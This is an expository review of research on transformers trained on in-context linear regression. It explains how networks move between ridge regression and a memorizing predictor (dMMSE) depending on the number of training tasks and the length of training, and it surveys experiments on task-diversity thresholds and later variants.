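# How transformers trained on in-context linear regression shift between general and memorizing solutions

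## In-context linear regression and its two ideal predictors

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to learn a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) gives an example in which a language model receives the pairs "up → down" and "low → high", then "small →", and outputs "big" without being told to produce antonyms. Large language models can do this with many kinds of task, although their basic training is to predict the next piece of text.

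In-context learning is hard to study in language because nobody can list the tasks in a corpus of web text or compute the best possible answer to each prompt. Researchers therefore also train transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on small mathematical problems. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, credit Garg and colleagues (2022) with starting this line of work. The input is a list of pairs (x, h(x)) for some function h, followed by one more x, and the network has to output h(x) for that last x. Linear functions became the standard case because statisticians have several well-understood algorithms for fitting them, and a trained network's predictions can be compared with those of each algorithm.

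A transformer trained on such problems can end up with either of two solutions. One is close to ridge regression, a textbook method that works for any linear function. The other works well only for the functions in the training data. Which solution a transformer resembles depends on how many functions its training data contained and how long it has been trained.

### The training set-up

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version of the problem with a limited number of functions. A *task* is a vector $w$ of $D$ numbers, which defines the linear function $w^\top x$. Before training, the experimenter draws $M$ tasks $w_1,\dots,w_M$ from a standard Gaussian distribution and keeps them fixed. The number $M$ is the *task diversity*.

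To make a training sequence, a program picks one task $w$ uniformly at random from the list. It draws $K$ input vectors $x_1,\dots,x_K$ from a standard Gaussian and computes the labels $y_k = w^\top x_k + \varepsilon_k$, where $\varepsilon_k$ is new Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Raventós and colleagues mostly use $D=8$, $K=16$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$.

The transformer receives $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on, and at every $x_k$ it outputs a prediction of $y_k$. A mask inside the network blocks all later entries, so the prediction depends only on the context $S_k$, which consists of the first $k-1$ inputs with their labels, followed by the input $x_k$ without its label. One sequence therefore holds $K$ regression problems about the same task, the first with no examples and the last with $K-1$. Training minimizes the squared error averaged over all of them:

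$$L(f)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f(S_k)-y_k\big)^2\right].$$

The averaging over positions matters because many regression algorithms arrive at the same prediction once the context is long enough, so the early predictions reveal more about what the network computes (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*).

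The expectation in the formula can be taken over either of two task distributions, which gives two losses. *In-distribution loss* is the error on fresh sequences generated from the $M$ training tasks. *Out-of-distribution loss* is the error on sequences generated from new tasks, drawn from the same Gaussian as the training tasks. The term "out-of-distribution" is slightly too strong, because the new tasks are of the same kind as the training tasks and simply were not in the training set.

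### Two priors and two posterior means

With squared error, the best possible predictor has a simple form. Fix a context $S_k$. For any prediction $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y_k)^2 \mid S_k\big] = \big(f-\mathbb{E}[y_k\mid S_k]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y_k\mid S_k).$$

The last term does not depend on $f$, so the error is smallest when $f$ equals the conditional mean of $y_k$. Because the noise averages to zero, that mean is $\hat w_k^\top x_k$, where $\hat w_k$ is the average task under the posterior, the probability distribution over tasks given the earlier examples. Bayes' rule supplies the posterior: multiply each task's prior probability by the likelihood of the observed labels under that task, then rescale so that the total is one. For Gaussian noise the likelihood of a task $w$ is proportional to

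$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}(y_j-w^\top x_j)^2\right).$$

All that remains is to choose the prior, and the set-up offers two natural candidates.

The first is the distribution the network actually trains on, with probability $1/M$ on each listed task. The posterior mean is then a weighted average of the training tasks:

$$\hat w_k^{\text{dMMSE}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j<k}(y_j-w_i^\top x_j)^2\right)w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j<k}(y_j-w_i^\top x_j)^2\right)}.$$

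Raventós and colleagues call this the discrete minimum mean squared error predictor, or dMMSE. It gives large weights to tasks that fit the examples well and weights near zero to tasks that fit badly. With no examples, the estimate is the plain average of the tasks in the list.

The second candidate is the Gaussian from which the list came. Stack the earlier inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the earlier labels in a vector $y$. The posterior density of $w$ is proportional to

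$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2-\frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2\right).$$

The exponent is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is itself Gaussian and its mean sits at its peak. Setting the gradient to zero gives $X^\top(y-Xw)=\sigma^2 w$, hence

$$\hat w_k^{\text{ridge}}=\left(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I\right)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

This is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the length of $w$. The prior and the noise together set the strength of the penalty to $\sigma^2$. With no examples, the estimate is zero.

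Ridge is the *general solution* because its formula contains none of the training tasks. The dMMSE formula contains all of them, so a network implementing it would have to store the list's $M \times D$ numbers in its weights in some form. This makes dMMSE the *memorizing solution*.

Transformers can learn the first predictor, ridge, well. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023) trained them with a new Gaussian task for every sequence, in effect with $M$ infinite. At each of the five ratios of noise variance to prior variance they tried, the network's predictions were closest to those of the ridge predictor that is optimal for that ratio. Ridge is also the best predictor on the training distribution when the supply of tasks is infinite, but not when the tasks come from a finite list.

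### Why dMMSE has the lower training loss

Averaging the decomposition above over training sequences gives, for any predictor $f$,

$$L_{\text{train}}(f)=L_{\text{train}}(\text{dMMSE})+\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f(S_k)-\hat y_k^{\text{dMMSE}}\big)^2\right].$$

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) builds its theory on an identity of this type, which splits the error into the gap between the model and the Bayes-optimal predictor and an uncertainty about the task that no model can remove. If $f$ is ridge, its extra loss on the training tasks is exactly its mean squared distance from dMMSE. The two are different functions at any finite $M$, so this distance is positive and dMMSE has the lower loss. On Gaussian tasks, by the same argument, dMMSE's extra loss is its mean squared distance from ridge.

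The gap shrinks as $M$ grows, because a long list of Gaussian draws resembles the Gaussian itself and a weighted sum over the list comes close to the corresponding integral. Carroll and colleagues note that, for any fixed context, the dMMSE estimate converges to the ridge estimate as $M$ goes to infinity. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, describe the same convergence through the statistics of the list, whose covariance approaches the identity matrix and whose higher-order departures from a Gaussian fade. Memorizing keeps some advantage at any finite $M$. In high dimensions this advantage shrinks slowly, since Raventós and colleagues observe that the tasks would have to cover a substantial part of a sphere before dMMSE came near ridge, and the number of tasks needed for this grows exponentially with $D$.

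On training tasks, the gap between the two predictors is concentrated in the early positions, where the estimates depend most on the prior. Suppose $D=8$ and the context holds three examples. The ridge estimate then lies in the three-dimensional space spanned by the inputs and is zero in the other five directions, so for a typical Gaussian task it misses about five eighths of the squared length of $w$. If the three examples are enough to single out one task from a list of 32, the dMMSE estimate is right in all eight directions. Later, when examples far outnumber dimensions, the data determine the task under either prior and the two estimates converge. Carroll and colleagues compared losses position by position on a task common to all their training lists and found that the losses varied most across $M$ within the first five positions.

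*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) draws a similar contrast for sequences from Markov chains, where each symbol depends on the one before. The memorizing predictor mainly needs enough evidence to identify the task. The general predictor has to estimate everything from the sequence, and its loss falls more gradually as the sequence grows.

### An example in one dimension

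In an example with $D=1$, each task is just a slope. The training list holds two tasks, 1 and −0.5, and the noise variance is 0.25. The context contains one pair, $x=1$ and $y=0.6$.

For dMMSE, the first task's prediction differs from the label by 0.4 and the second's by 1.1. The likelihoods are proportional to $e^{-0.16/0.5}\approx 0.726$ and $e^{-1.21/0.5}\approx 0.089$, which normalize to weights of 0.891 and 0.109. The estimated slope is $0.891\times 1+0.109\times(-0.5)\approx 0.84$. Ridge gives $0.6/(1+0.25)=0.48$. A slope of 0.6 would fit the observation exactly, so the dMMSE estimate is shifted towards the nearest listed task and the ridge estimate towards zero.

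Now suppose the true slope is 0.6, a task not on the list, and more examples follow. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every example be the same noiseless pair $x=1$, $y=0.6$.

| Examples in the context | dMMSE estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

The ridge estimate converges to 0.6. The dMMSE estimate rises past 0.6 and converges to 1, and its error grows with each example after the first. Each example multiplies the odds of task 1 against task −0.5 by $e^{2.1}$, or about eight, because task 1 fits the data better and the prior includes only these two tasks. Random inputs and noisy labels make the path jagged, but the log-odds still increase by 2.1 per example on average.

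With a slope of 0.2, dMMSE would instead drift to −0.5, which is slightly closer to 0.2 than 1 is. The drift would be slow because the log-odds would change by only 0.3 per example. If the labels have no noise, dMMSE stops averaging and selects the training task with the smallest squared error on the context (*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, 2025).

On a listed task, dMMSE is instead the more accurate predictor. Suppose the true slope is 1 and the first pair is $x=1$, $y=1$. The dMMSE estimate is already 0.98, while the ridge estimate is 0.80 and needs eight such examples to reach 0.97. dMMSE's only advantage in training is that it gets close to the true slope with fewer examples. On training tasks, the two predictors therefore differ mostly when examples are few. On a new task, the difference persists however long the context grows, because dMMSE converges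 to the wrong slope.

### Memorizing tasks without memorizing sequences

No training sequence ever repeats in this setting, so the network cannot "memorize" in the usual sense of storing its training examples and doing worse on fresh ones. The standard run of Raventós and colleagues has 500,000 steps with 256 sequences each, or 128 million sequences, all with new inputs and new noise. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), who train their models in the same way, point out in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that only the set of tasks is finite. With $M=1024$ tasks, the standard run contains about 125,000 different sequences for each task.

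Training error matches error on held-out sequences from the same tasks, so the usual sign of overfitting is absent. A network that moves from ridge to dMMSE gets better at predicting new sequences from its training tasks. The increase in error shows up only when someone tests the network on tasks outside the training list.

### Measuring which predictor a network resembles

Losses alone can mislead. A network whose in-distribution loss is somewhat above that of dMMSE might be close to ridge, or it might be a half-trained network that resembles neither. Raventós and colleagues therefore compare predictions directly. For a network $f$ and a reference predictor $g$, their distance is

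$$\Delta(f,g)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{KD}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f(S_k)-g(S_k)\big)^2\right],$$

with the average taken either over sequences from the training tasks or over sequences from new Gaussian tasks. The choice matters, since a network can track dMMSE closely on familiar tasks and do something else on unfamiliar ones. By the identity given earlier, the in-distribution distance to dMMSE, multiplied by $D$, is exactly the network's excess training loss. The in-distribution distance to ridge is new information.

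Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) combine the two distances into a single number in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They subtract the network's distance to the memorizing predictor from its distance to the general one, divide by the distance between the two predictors, and rescale so that 0 means a match with the general predictor and 1 a match with the memorizing one. This number is useful for maps that cover many training runs, but the separate distances are still worth having because a value of 0.5 can mean either a blend of the two predictors or a network equally far from both.

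Either way, these measurements are of behaviour, and Aswadi and colleagues warn that different posteriors over tasks can yield identical predictions. In their two-dimensional illustration, a single example $x=(1,1)$, $y=1$ leads to the same posterior mean, (0.5, 0.5), under a Gaussian prior and under a "spike-and-slab" prior, which puts extra probability near zero. The posteriors have quite different shapes, but squared error on the mean prediction does not distinguish them. A small distance to ridge therefore shows that a network predicts as ridge does on the tested sequences, but not that it carries out the ridge computation internally.

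### Two uses of the word "Bayesian"

Much of the literature calls something in this setting Bayesian, and the word refers to two different inferences.

Bayesian inference can take place within a single sequence, where the unknown is the task $w$, the data are the examples in the context, and the network's weights stay fixed. Both dMMSE and ridge are Bayesian predictors in this sense. They differ only in their prior, which for dMMSE is the distribution the network trained on and for ridge is not. Raventós and colleagues use "non-Bayesian" in-context learning to mean that a network departs from the posterior mean under the *training* prior.

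The other inference concerns training as a whole. The unknown is now the full set of network weights $\theta$, and the data are the $n$ training sequences. Given a prior $\varphi(\theta)$ over weights and an average loss $\ell_n(\theta)$ (strictly, a negative log-likelihood), the posterior probability of a region $U$ of weight space is proportional to

$$\int_U \exp\big(-n\,\ell_n(\theta)\big)\,\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

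Carroll and colleagues use this posterior to reason about when a region that implements ridge should give way to one that implements dMMSE. Training follows gradients rather than sampling from a posterior, so they treat this as an analogy whose usefulness has to be shown. Wurgaft and colleagues use a simpler posterior, over just the two predictors, that training updates. Each predictor then does its own inference within the sequence, so they call their model hierarchical.

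If a network keeps predicting like ridge although dMMSE would lower its training loss, Raventós and colleagues interpret this as non-Bayesian in-context learning. Carroll and colleagues suggest "non-Bayesian pre-training" as another description. In their description, the network's predictions may be perfectly Bayesian under the Gaussian prior, while its weights change during training in a different way from a posterior over weights as data accumulate.

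### Two patterns in opposite orders

Raventós and colleagues varied $M$ and found that, at the end of training, networks behave like dMMSE when $M$ is small and like ridge when $M$ is above a *task-diversity threshold*. Panwar and colleagues observed that some networks first generalize to a broad set of tasks and later "forget" them as training continues. Carroll and colleagues named this pattern *transient ridge*. At intermediate $M$, a network approaches ridge early in training and then shifts toward dMMSE.

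As task diversity increases, the memorizing solution appears first and the general one second, but over training time the order is reversed. The two orders are compatible if networks trained on more tasks switch to dMMSE later. If all the runs stop at the same step, the networks with few tasks will already have switched, while those with many tasks will not. Researchers dispute whether the networks with many tasks would eventually switch or would stay with ridge however long they trained.

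Neither pattern follows from the training objective. At every finite $M$, the predictor that minimizes in-distribution loss is dMMSE, which uses each context to infer which listed task generated it. Turnbull and Simon call generalization to new tasks "rather paradoxical" for this reason. The late move to dMMSE lowers the loss, so it is easier to explain than why a network comes close to ridge at all, when nothing in its training data requires a method that works on tasks outside the list.

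## Experiments that vary the number of training tasks

Raventós and colleagues trained a separate transformer for each of many values of $M$, up to $2^{20}$ (about a million), and compared the trained networks with dMMSE and ridge. Their base model uses the GPT-2 architecture with eight layers, 128-dimensional embeddings and two attention heads. For experiments that needed more compute, they used a small model with four layers and 64-dimensional embeddings. They usually trained both models on the standard problem for 500,000 steps, with a learning rate that rose for the first half of the run and fell for the second.

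Up to about $2^6=64$ training tasks, the fully trained base model matches dMMSE. With more tasks, its loss moves away from dMMSE's and towards ridge's, on both training tasks and new tasks. Even a perfect memorizer would show some of this shift towards ridge, because dMMSE itself approaches ridge as the number of training tasks $M$ grows. But the transformer gets close to ridge at a much smaller $M$ than dMMSE does, and in between it clearly beats dMMSE on new tasks while doing somewhat worse on the tasks it trained on.

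### How the threshold is defined

The loss changes gradually with $M$, so it does not reveal a threshold. To find one, Raventós and colleagues kept $M$ fixed and trained the network on more data. One would expect more data to bring the network closer to dMMSE at every $M$, since dMMSE minimizes the training loss.

They raised the batch size from 256 sequences to 512 and then 1024, keeping the number of steps fixed. As expected, for $M$ between $2^{10}$ and $2^{14}$, the networks trained on more data ended further from ridge. The effect reversed between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), and above that point more data left the network closer to ridge on both training tasks and new ones. They define the task-diversity threshold as the point where this reversal occurs. To find it, they plot the distance to ridge on new tasks against $M$ for two batch sizes and see where the curves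 cross.

The networks above the threshold see plenty of examples of each task. With 32,768 tasks, the standard run contains about 3,900 sequences per task, and the run with the largest batches contains about 15,600. Each sequence holds 16 noisy measurements of the task's vector, which has eight entries.

Doubling the number of steps instead of the batch size gave the same crossing point. Raventós and colleagues also compared runs with the same total number of sequences but different batch sizes (128, 256 and 512), and the finished networks behaved identically. Within this range, the results therefore depended on the amount of data per task, not on how it was divided into batches. The researchers infer from the opposite movements on the two sides of the threshold that the gradual crossover would become a sharp phase transition with infinitely many sequences per task. They are extrapolating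 from a fourfold increase in data, and later work disputes their conclusion.

### Dimension, model size and weight decay

The small model has a lower threshold, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. To vary the dimension, Raventós and colleagues used a larger network with 12 layers and 256-dimensional embeddings, set $K=2D$, and increased the noise with $D$ to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant.

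| Layers | Embedding size | $D$ | Threshold in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 8 | between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ |
| 8 | 128 | 8 | between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ |
| 12 | 256 | 8 | about $2^{14}$ |
| 12 | 256 | 16 | about $2^{15}$ |
| 12 | 256 | 32 | about $2^{16}$ |

Doubling the dimension roughly doubles the threshold, which suggests about linear growth, although there are only three data points. At $M=2^{20}$, the distance between dMMSE and ridge on new tasks grows considerably with $D$, while the transformer's distance to ridge hardly changes. The transformer can therefore approach ridge even when the training tasks do not fill the space of possible tasks.

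Greater capacity raises the threshold, up to a point. In the small model, either more layers or wider embeddings had this effect. In the base model, wider embeddings made no difference. Raventós and colleagues suggest that the small model is still in a range where capacity limits it and the base model is not. The table fits this reading. From the first row to the second, the number of weights in the transformer layers increases about eightfold and so does the threshold. From the second row to the third, the weights increase another sixfold and the threshold does not rise at all. (The larger network also trained with a lower learning rate, so the last comparison is not clean.)

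Weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero during training, lowers the threshold, so networks reach the general solution at a smaller $M$. The effect was consistent over three orders of magnitude of penalty strength. However, networks trained with weight decay matched ridge less closely above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues take the result as a hint that some implicit form of regularization has a similar effect in runs without weight decay.

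Another experiment drew the entries of each task vector from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Ridge regression is then no longer the best predictor for new tasks. The best predictor has no convenient formula, so the reference was a transformer trained on unlimited Laplace tasks. The threshold again fell between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks, and above it, more data brought the loss on new Laplace tasks closer to that of the reference. This makes it harder to argue that transformers simply have ridge regression built in as a default, since the general solution appears to depend on the distribution the training tasks came from.

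### Three checks on the general solution

A network might do well on average over new tasks because many of them happen to lie near a training task. To test this, Raventós and colleagues took pairs of training tasks $w_i$ and $w_j$ and measured the loss along a path between them,

$$w_\alpha=\frac{\lVert w_i\rVert+\lVert w_j\rVert}{2}\cdot\frac{\alpha w_i+(1-\alpha)w_j}{\lVert \alpha w_i+(1-\alpha)w_j\rVert},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

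The rescaling matters because the plain midpoint of two random task vectors is shorter than either, and a shorter task vector gives smaller labels, which are easier to predict. The middle of the path is typically far from every training task. With $2^5$ training tasks, the network's loss follows that of dMMSE along the whole path and is much worse than ridge's in the middle. With $2^{10}$ tasks, the network beats dMMSE in the middle but does worse than ridge. With $2^{15}$ tasks, its loss equals ridge's everywhere on the path.

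Another possibility is that the network tries to memorize the list and stores it imprecisely. A blurred list would cover more of the space and might pass for generalization. The *smoothed dMMSE* predictor makes this idea exact. It replaces each listed task with a small Gaussian cloud of variance $\epsilon^2$ around it. For the cloud around $w_i$, the posterior mean is

$$\hat w_i=\left(X^\top X+\frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2}I\right)^{-1}\left(X^\top y+\frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2}w_i\right),$$

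which is ridge regression with shrinkage towards $w_i$ instead of towards zero. The final estimate is an average of these, with more weight on clouds that account well for the examples. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, the predictor becomes dMMSE. If $\epsilon$ is very large, the clouds merge into one prior that is far too wide.

Raventós and colleagues chose the $\epsilon$ that gave the smoothed predictor its lowest loss on new tasks, an advantage the transformer did not have. The transformer still did better from $2^{13}$ tasks upwards. This rules out a memory that blurs every task by the same amount in every direction, but not every kind of imperfect memory. A network could, for instance, merge neighbouring tasks or store some directions more precisely than others.

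The remaining check compares weights instead of predictions. At each $M$, including unlimited tasks, they trained four small models that shared their initial weights, inputs and noise and differed only in the random draw of tasks. For a network with weights $\theta_1$ trained on $M$ tasks and one with weights $\theta_2$ trained on unlimited tasks, the *loss barrier* is

$$L\left(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right)-\frac{L(\theta_1)+L(\theta_2)}{2},$$

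where $L$ is the training loss on the first network's own $M$ tasks. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces a useless one, so a small barrier indicates that both lie in the same valley of the loss. The barriers were large below about $2^{13}$ tasks and small above. Networks trained on many tasks also ended closer in weight space to the unlimited-task networks than those trained on few.

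This fits the behavioural results, with the barriers changing slightly above the small model's threshold of $2^{11}$ to $2^{12}$ tasks. It shows that training on many tasks and on unlimited tasks leads to the same region, but not that training must stop there. A path to a lower loss could leave the region in a direction that the straight line between two networks does not follow.

### The step of closest approach

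The most obvious objection to the threshold is that the networks above it had not trained for long enough. Raventós and colleagues examined this with the small model by following the distance to ridge during training. At low $M$ the distance falls, reaches a minimum at some step $t^*$, and rises again as the network moves towards dMMSE. For $M$ up to $2^{10}$, the step of closest approach follows a power law,

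$$t^*\propto M^{0.47}.$$

Doubling the number of tasks therefore delays the turn away from ridge by a factor of about 1.4, and quadrupling it nearly doubles $t^*$. Each task's share of the data shrinks as $1/M$, so the number of sequences per task at that point falls roughly as $M^{-0.53}$. With four times as many tasks, the network turns away from ridge after training on about half as many sequences per task.

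If the power law continued, a network with $2^{12}$ tasks would turn at about twice the step of one with $2^{10}$ tasks. To allow for late turns, they extended training to 2 million steps at batch size 512. Above $2^{10}$ tasks, the distance to ridge fell throughout the run, so $t^*$ was the last step, later than the power law predicts. The threshold stayed between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, even though the run used eight times as much data as the standard one. Above the threshold, the learning curves closely resembled those of a network trained on unlimited tasks.

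Raventós and colleagues conclude that underfitting alone does not explain the threshold and that the learning dynamics differ on its two sides. The break in the power law is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which the turn is delayed at a steady rate as $M$ grows. It is weaker evidence against a delay that grows much more steeply at high $M$, because the recorded value of 2 million is only a lower bound on $t^*$. They also acknowledge that the learning rate decays. In the long runs it peaked at step 250,000 and then fell linearly to zero, so the network became less and less able to change late in the run, when a delayed turn would have to occur. The two signs of a transition also do not coincide exactly, since the power law breaks just above $2^{10}$ tasks and the curves for different amounts of data cross above $2^{11}$.

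### Is the general solution non-Bayesian?

Xie and colleagues proposed that a language model learns a prior over the tasks in its training data and, given a prompt, infers which of them is at work. In the regression problem, this implies that the transformer should match dMMSE, which it does at low $M$ but not at $M=2^{15}$. At that $M$, dMMSE still does significantly worse than ridge on new tasks, so the two predictors have not become the same. More data makes the transformer's mismatch with dMMSE larger, even though matching dMMSE would lower the training loss. Raventós and colleagues therefore call in-context learning here "non-Bayesian" in their title, and argue that Bayesian inference over the training tasks cannot fully explain how a transformer learns new ones.

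The reply is that ridge is also Bayesian, but under a different prior from dMMSE. Panwar and colleagues found that transformers match the Bayesian predictor on a wide range of other function classes. They call the departures from it in this problem "apparent" and look for their cause in the course of training. On this view, the network does Bayesian inference at every $M$, and only the prior changes.

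Both descriptions fit the same measurements, and the choice between them is partly one of vocabulary. But many predictors count as Bayesian if the prior can be chosen after the fact, so calling a network Bayesian is informative only if one can say in advance which prior it will have. For ridge one can, since the prior is the Gaussian from which the experimenter drew the list of training tasks, and the Laplace experiment suggests that this rule is not specific to Gaussians. However, the training objective rewards the prior over the list itself, and the reply does not explain how the network arrives at the distribution from which the tasks were drawn.

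In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, each training sequence had a new task, so $M$ was unlimited, but every task came from a cap on the unit sphere, meaning all directions within some angle of a fixed one. The Bayesian predictor for the cap assigns zero probability to tasks outside it, so on a task nearly opposite the cap's centre, the best it can do is choose the nearest direction inside. Transformers trained on sufficiently large caps did much better than this, and nobody has identified a prior that would reproduce their predictions.

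### Replications and variants

The basic pattern has replicated well. Panwar and colleagues trained one network for each power of two from $2^1$ to $2^{20}$ tasks, again with $D=8$, and measured the out-of-distribution loss after 15 examples. Networks trained on up to $2^6$ tasks matched dMMSE, those trained on $2^{12}$ or more matched ridge, and those in between matched neither. The upper boundary is the $M$ at which the final loss looks like that of ridge. It is lower than the threshold of the base model in Raventós and colleagues, but that threshold is defined differently, as the $M$ at which more data stops moving the network away from ridge.

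They also found the pattern in a problem where the things to memorize are sets of features instead of vectors. Each function is a weighted sum of 10 of the 55 possible products of two inputs. The training data contain between 10 and 5,000 of the roughly 29 billion possible sets of ten products, with new weights in every sequence. Networks trained on few sets failed on sets they had not seen. As the number of training sets increased, the error on unseen sets fell and the error on the training sets rose, until the two were almost identical. The networks then behaved like Lasso, a regression method that favours solutions with few nonzero coefficients, applied to all 55 products.

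Carroll and colleagues replicated the regression experiment with a two-layer transformer of 2.65 million parameters and half the noise variance. They also nested the task lists, so that each longer list contains all the shorter ones. This makes it possible to compare every network on the same first task, whereas in an ordinary sweep networks with different $M$ train on entirely different tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues report the same transition from memorizing to general predictions in all their regression conditions after 100,000 steps, and in a discrete problem about drawing balls from urns.

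Training on more tasks does not always make a network worse on those tasks. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares two versions of a solvable attention model, one with fixed features and one that adapts its features during training, using 24 to 192 training tasks in 24 dimensions. In both versions, increasing the number of tasks narrowed the gap between the error on training tasks and the error on unseen ones. With fixed features, error fell on unseen tasks but rose on training tasks, as in the transformer experiments. With adaptive features, the gap narrowed mainly because error on unseen tasks fell.

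### Why a count of tasks is an incomplete measure

In the original experiment, every direction in task space is equally likely, so the only property of the training tasks that varies is their number, $M$. Several later studies give the tasks more structure, and the same $M$ can then lead to very different results.

The experiments with spherical caps varied the angle of the cap, with an unlimited number of training tasks. With $D=10$ and no label noise, networks trained on caps of less than about 120 degrees performed well only inside the cap. Above that angle, they performed about equally well on the whole sphere, including the part excluded from training. Label noise with variance 0.25 moved the transition to about 135 degrees. Changing the dimension or the number of layers did not move it, unlike the threshold in $M$, which depends on both.

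The same study then also limited the number of tasks, $M$, to between 4 and 2,048 and trained 480 networks on combinations of angle and $M$. The results fell into three regimes. With few tasks, networks failed even on new tasks from inside the cap. With many tasks from a small cap, they succeeded only inside it, and with many tasks from a large cap, they succeeded everywhere. The boundary for success outside the cap is diagonal in angle and $M$, so the number of tasks needed depends on the angle.

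Other studies use *linear attention*, a simplified attention layer without the softmax function, because its error can be calculated. Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, consider tasks that all lie in an $r$-dimensional subspace of the $D$-dimensional space. When the dimension, the context length and the number of training tasks $M$ are all large, the behaviour changes sharply at $M=r$. The training tasks span at most $M$ directions, so if $M$ is below $r$, the training data miss some directions of the subspace. With noiseless labels, ample data and long contexts, the error on new tasks from the subspace is then about $1-M/r$ of the label variance, which is the share of directions missing from training. Once $M$ exceeds $r$, this error disappears.

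Accuracy on new tasks of the same kind therefore depends on the number of tasks relative to the rank, so 20 tasks can be plenty or far too few. When $M$ exceeds $r$, lowering the rank makes the network more accurate within the subspace but less accurate on Gaussian tasks from the full space. Takanami and colleagues repeated the experiment with a one-layer softmax model and $D=20$. Errors within the subspace again decreased as the rank fell, but no sharp transition appeared. They did not test the very long contexts in which the theory predicts one.

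Even an unlimited number of tasks fails to help if the tasks miss part of the space. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, draw each task from one of several low-dimensional subspaces and measure diversity by how many directions the subspaces do not share. Suppose training uses two subspaces at right angles, and the test tasks come from a third that lies between them at angle $\theta$ from the first. A training task has zero probability of falling there. Kwon and colleagues prove that the optimal linear attention model nevertheless reaches the noise floor $\sigma^2$ for every $\theta$, given long enough contexts. If the test subspace instead tilts by $\theta$ out of the combined span of the training subspaces, the error is

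$$q\sin^2\theta+\sigma^2,$$

where $q$ is the dimension of that span. A GPT-2 model with $D=20$ and $q=10$ showed the same two behaviours.

The reason is easiest to see in linear attention, whose prediction is linear in the labels. Its expected squared error therefore depends on the tasks only through the average squares and products of their weights, so it is the same for a mixture of two subspaces as for a single Gaussian over their combined span. This kind of task diversity also speeds up training when the subspaces overlap. The model learns the shared directions first and the others soon after, and the initial plateau in the loss is shorter than with a single Gaussian over the same span.

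Kwon and colleagues propose the span condition as a general explanation for success on unfamiliar tasks. The cap experiments show that it cannot be sufficient for ordinary transformers. Even a 15-degree cap contains directions that span the whole space, yet networks trained on that cap fail outside it. Linear attention is also a limited guide to memorization because, as Turnbull and Simon point out, it cannot express dMMSE. When such a model fails on new tasks, it fails because directions are missing or poorly estimated, not because it has switched to the memorizing solution.

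More training tasks can increase test error when training and test tasks differ. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) used training tasks that varied more along some directions in task space than others. In their linear attention model, adding training tasks reduced the error on test tasks from the same distribution. For test tasks that lay along directions with little variation in training, the error could fall and then rise, or rise throughout. A plausible explanation is that with more training tasks, the model learns more accurately along which directions tasks usually have small components, and it then discounts those directions more heavily even when the test task lies along them.

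They derived a measure of misalignment from the training covariance, the test covariance and $M/D$, and tested it on a two-layer softmax transformer with $D=20$. Its rank correlation with the transformer's error was 0.99. A much simpler measure that ignores $M$ and compares only the two covariances reached 0.96, so the covariances accounted for most of the differences in error between test distributions. According to the theory, the original sweep could not have revealed this because when training tasks vary equally in all directions, every test covariance of the same total size gives the same error.

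Turnbull and Simon go further and argue that the count matters only through how closely the list resembles a Gaussian.

### What finished networks leave out

A sweep over $M$ shows how each network behaves at the end of training, but not how its predictions changed along the way. For example, a network trained on $2^9$ tasks might end with predictions between those of dMMSE and ridge. It could have been moving slowly from dMMSE towards ridge when training stopped, it could have reached ridge much earlier and been moving towards dMMSE, or it could have settled permanently in between. All three would give the same point on a plot of final loss against $M$.

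Comparing runs with two amounts of data only partly answers this question. Raventós and colleagues trained networks for 500,000 and 1 million steps, but each run has its own schedule and lowers its learning rate at a different time, so the shorter run is not an earlier point in the longer one. The comparison shows in which direction a larger training budget shifts the end point. A network above the threshold might still have turned towards dMMSE with a budget larger than either, and the finished networks look the same whether or not more training would cause that turn.

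## Experiments that follow behaviour through training

Panwar and colleagues resolved the ambiguity of the finished networks by measuring both losses throughout each run. They used the base architecture and training schedule of Raventós and colleagues. At $M=2^9$, the network reaches ridge partway through training and then moves away from it, so its final position between the two predictors reflects an incomplete shift from ridge to dMMSE. How much the network forgets ridge depends on the number of training tasks.

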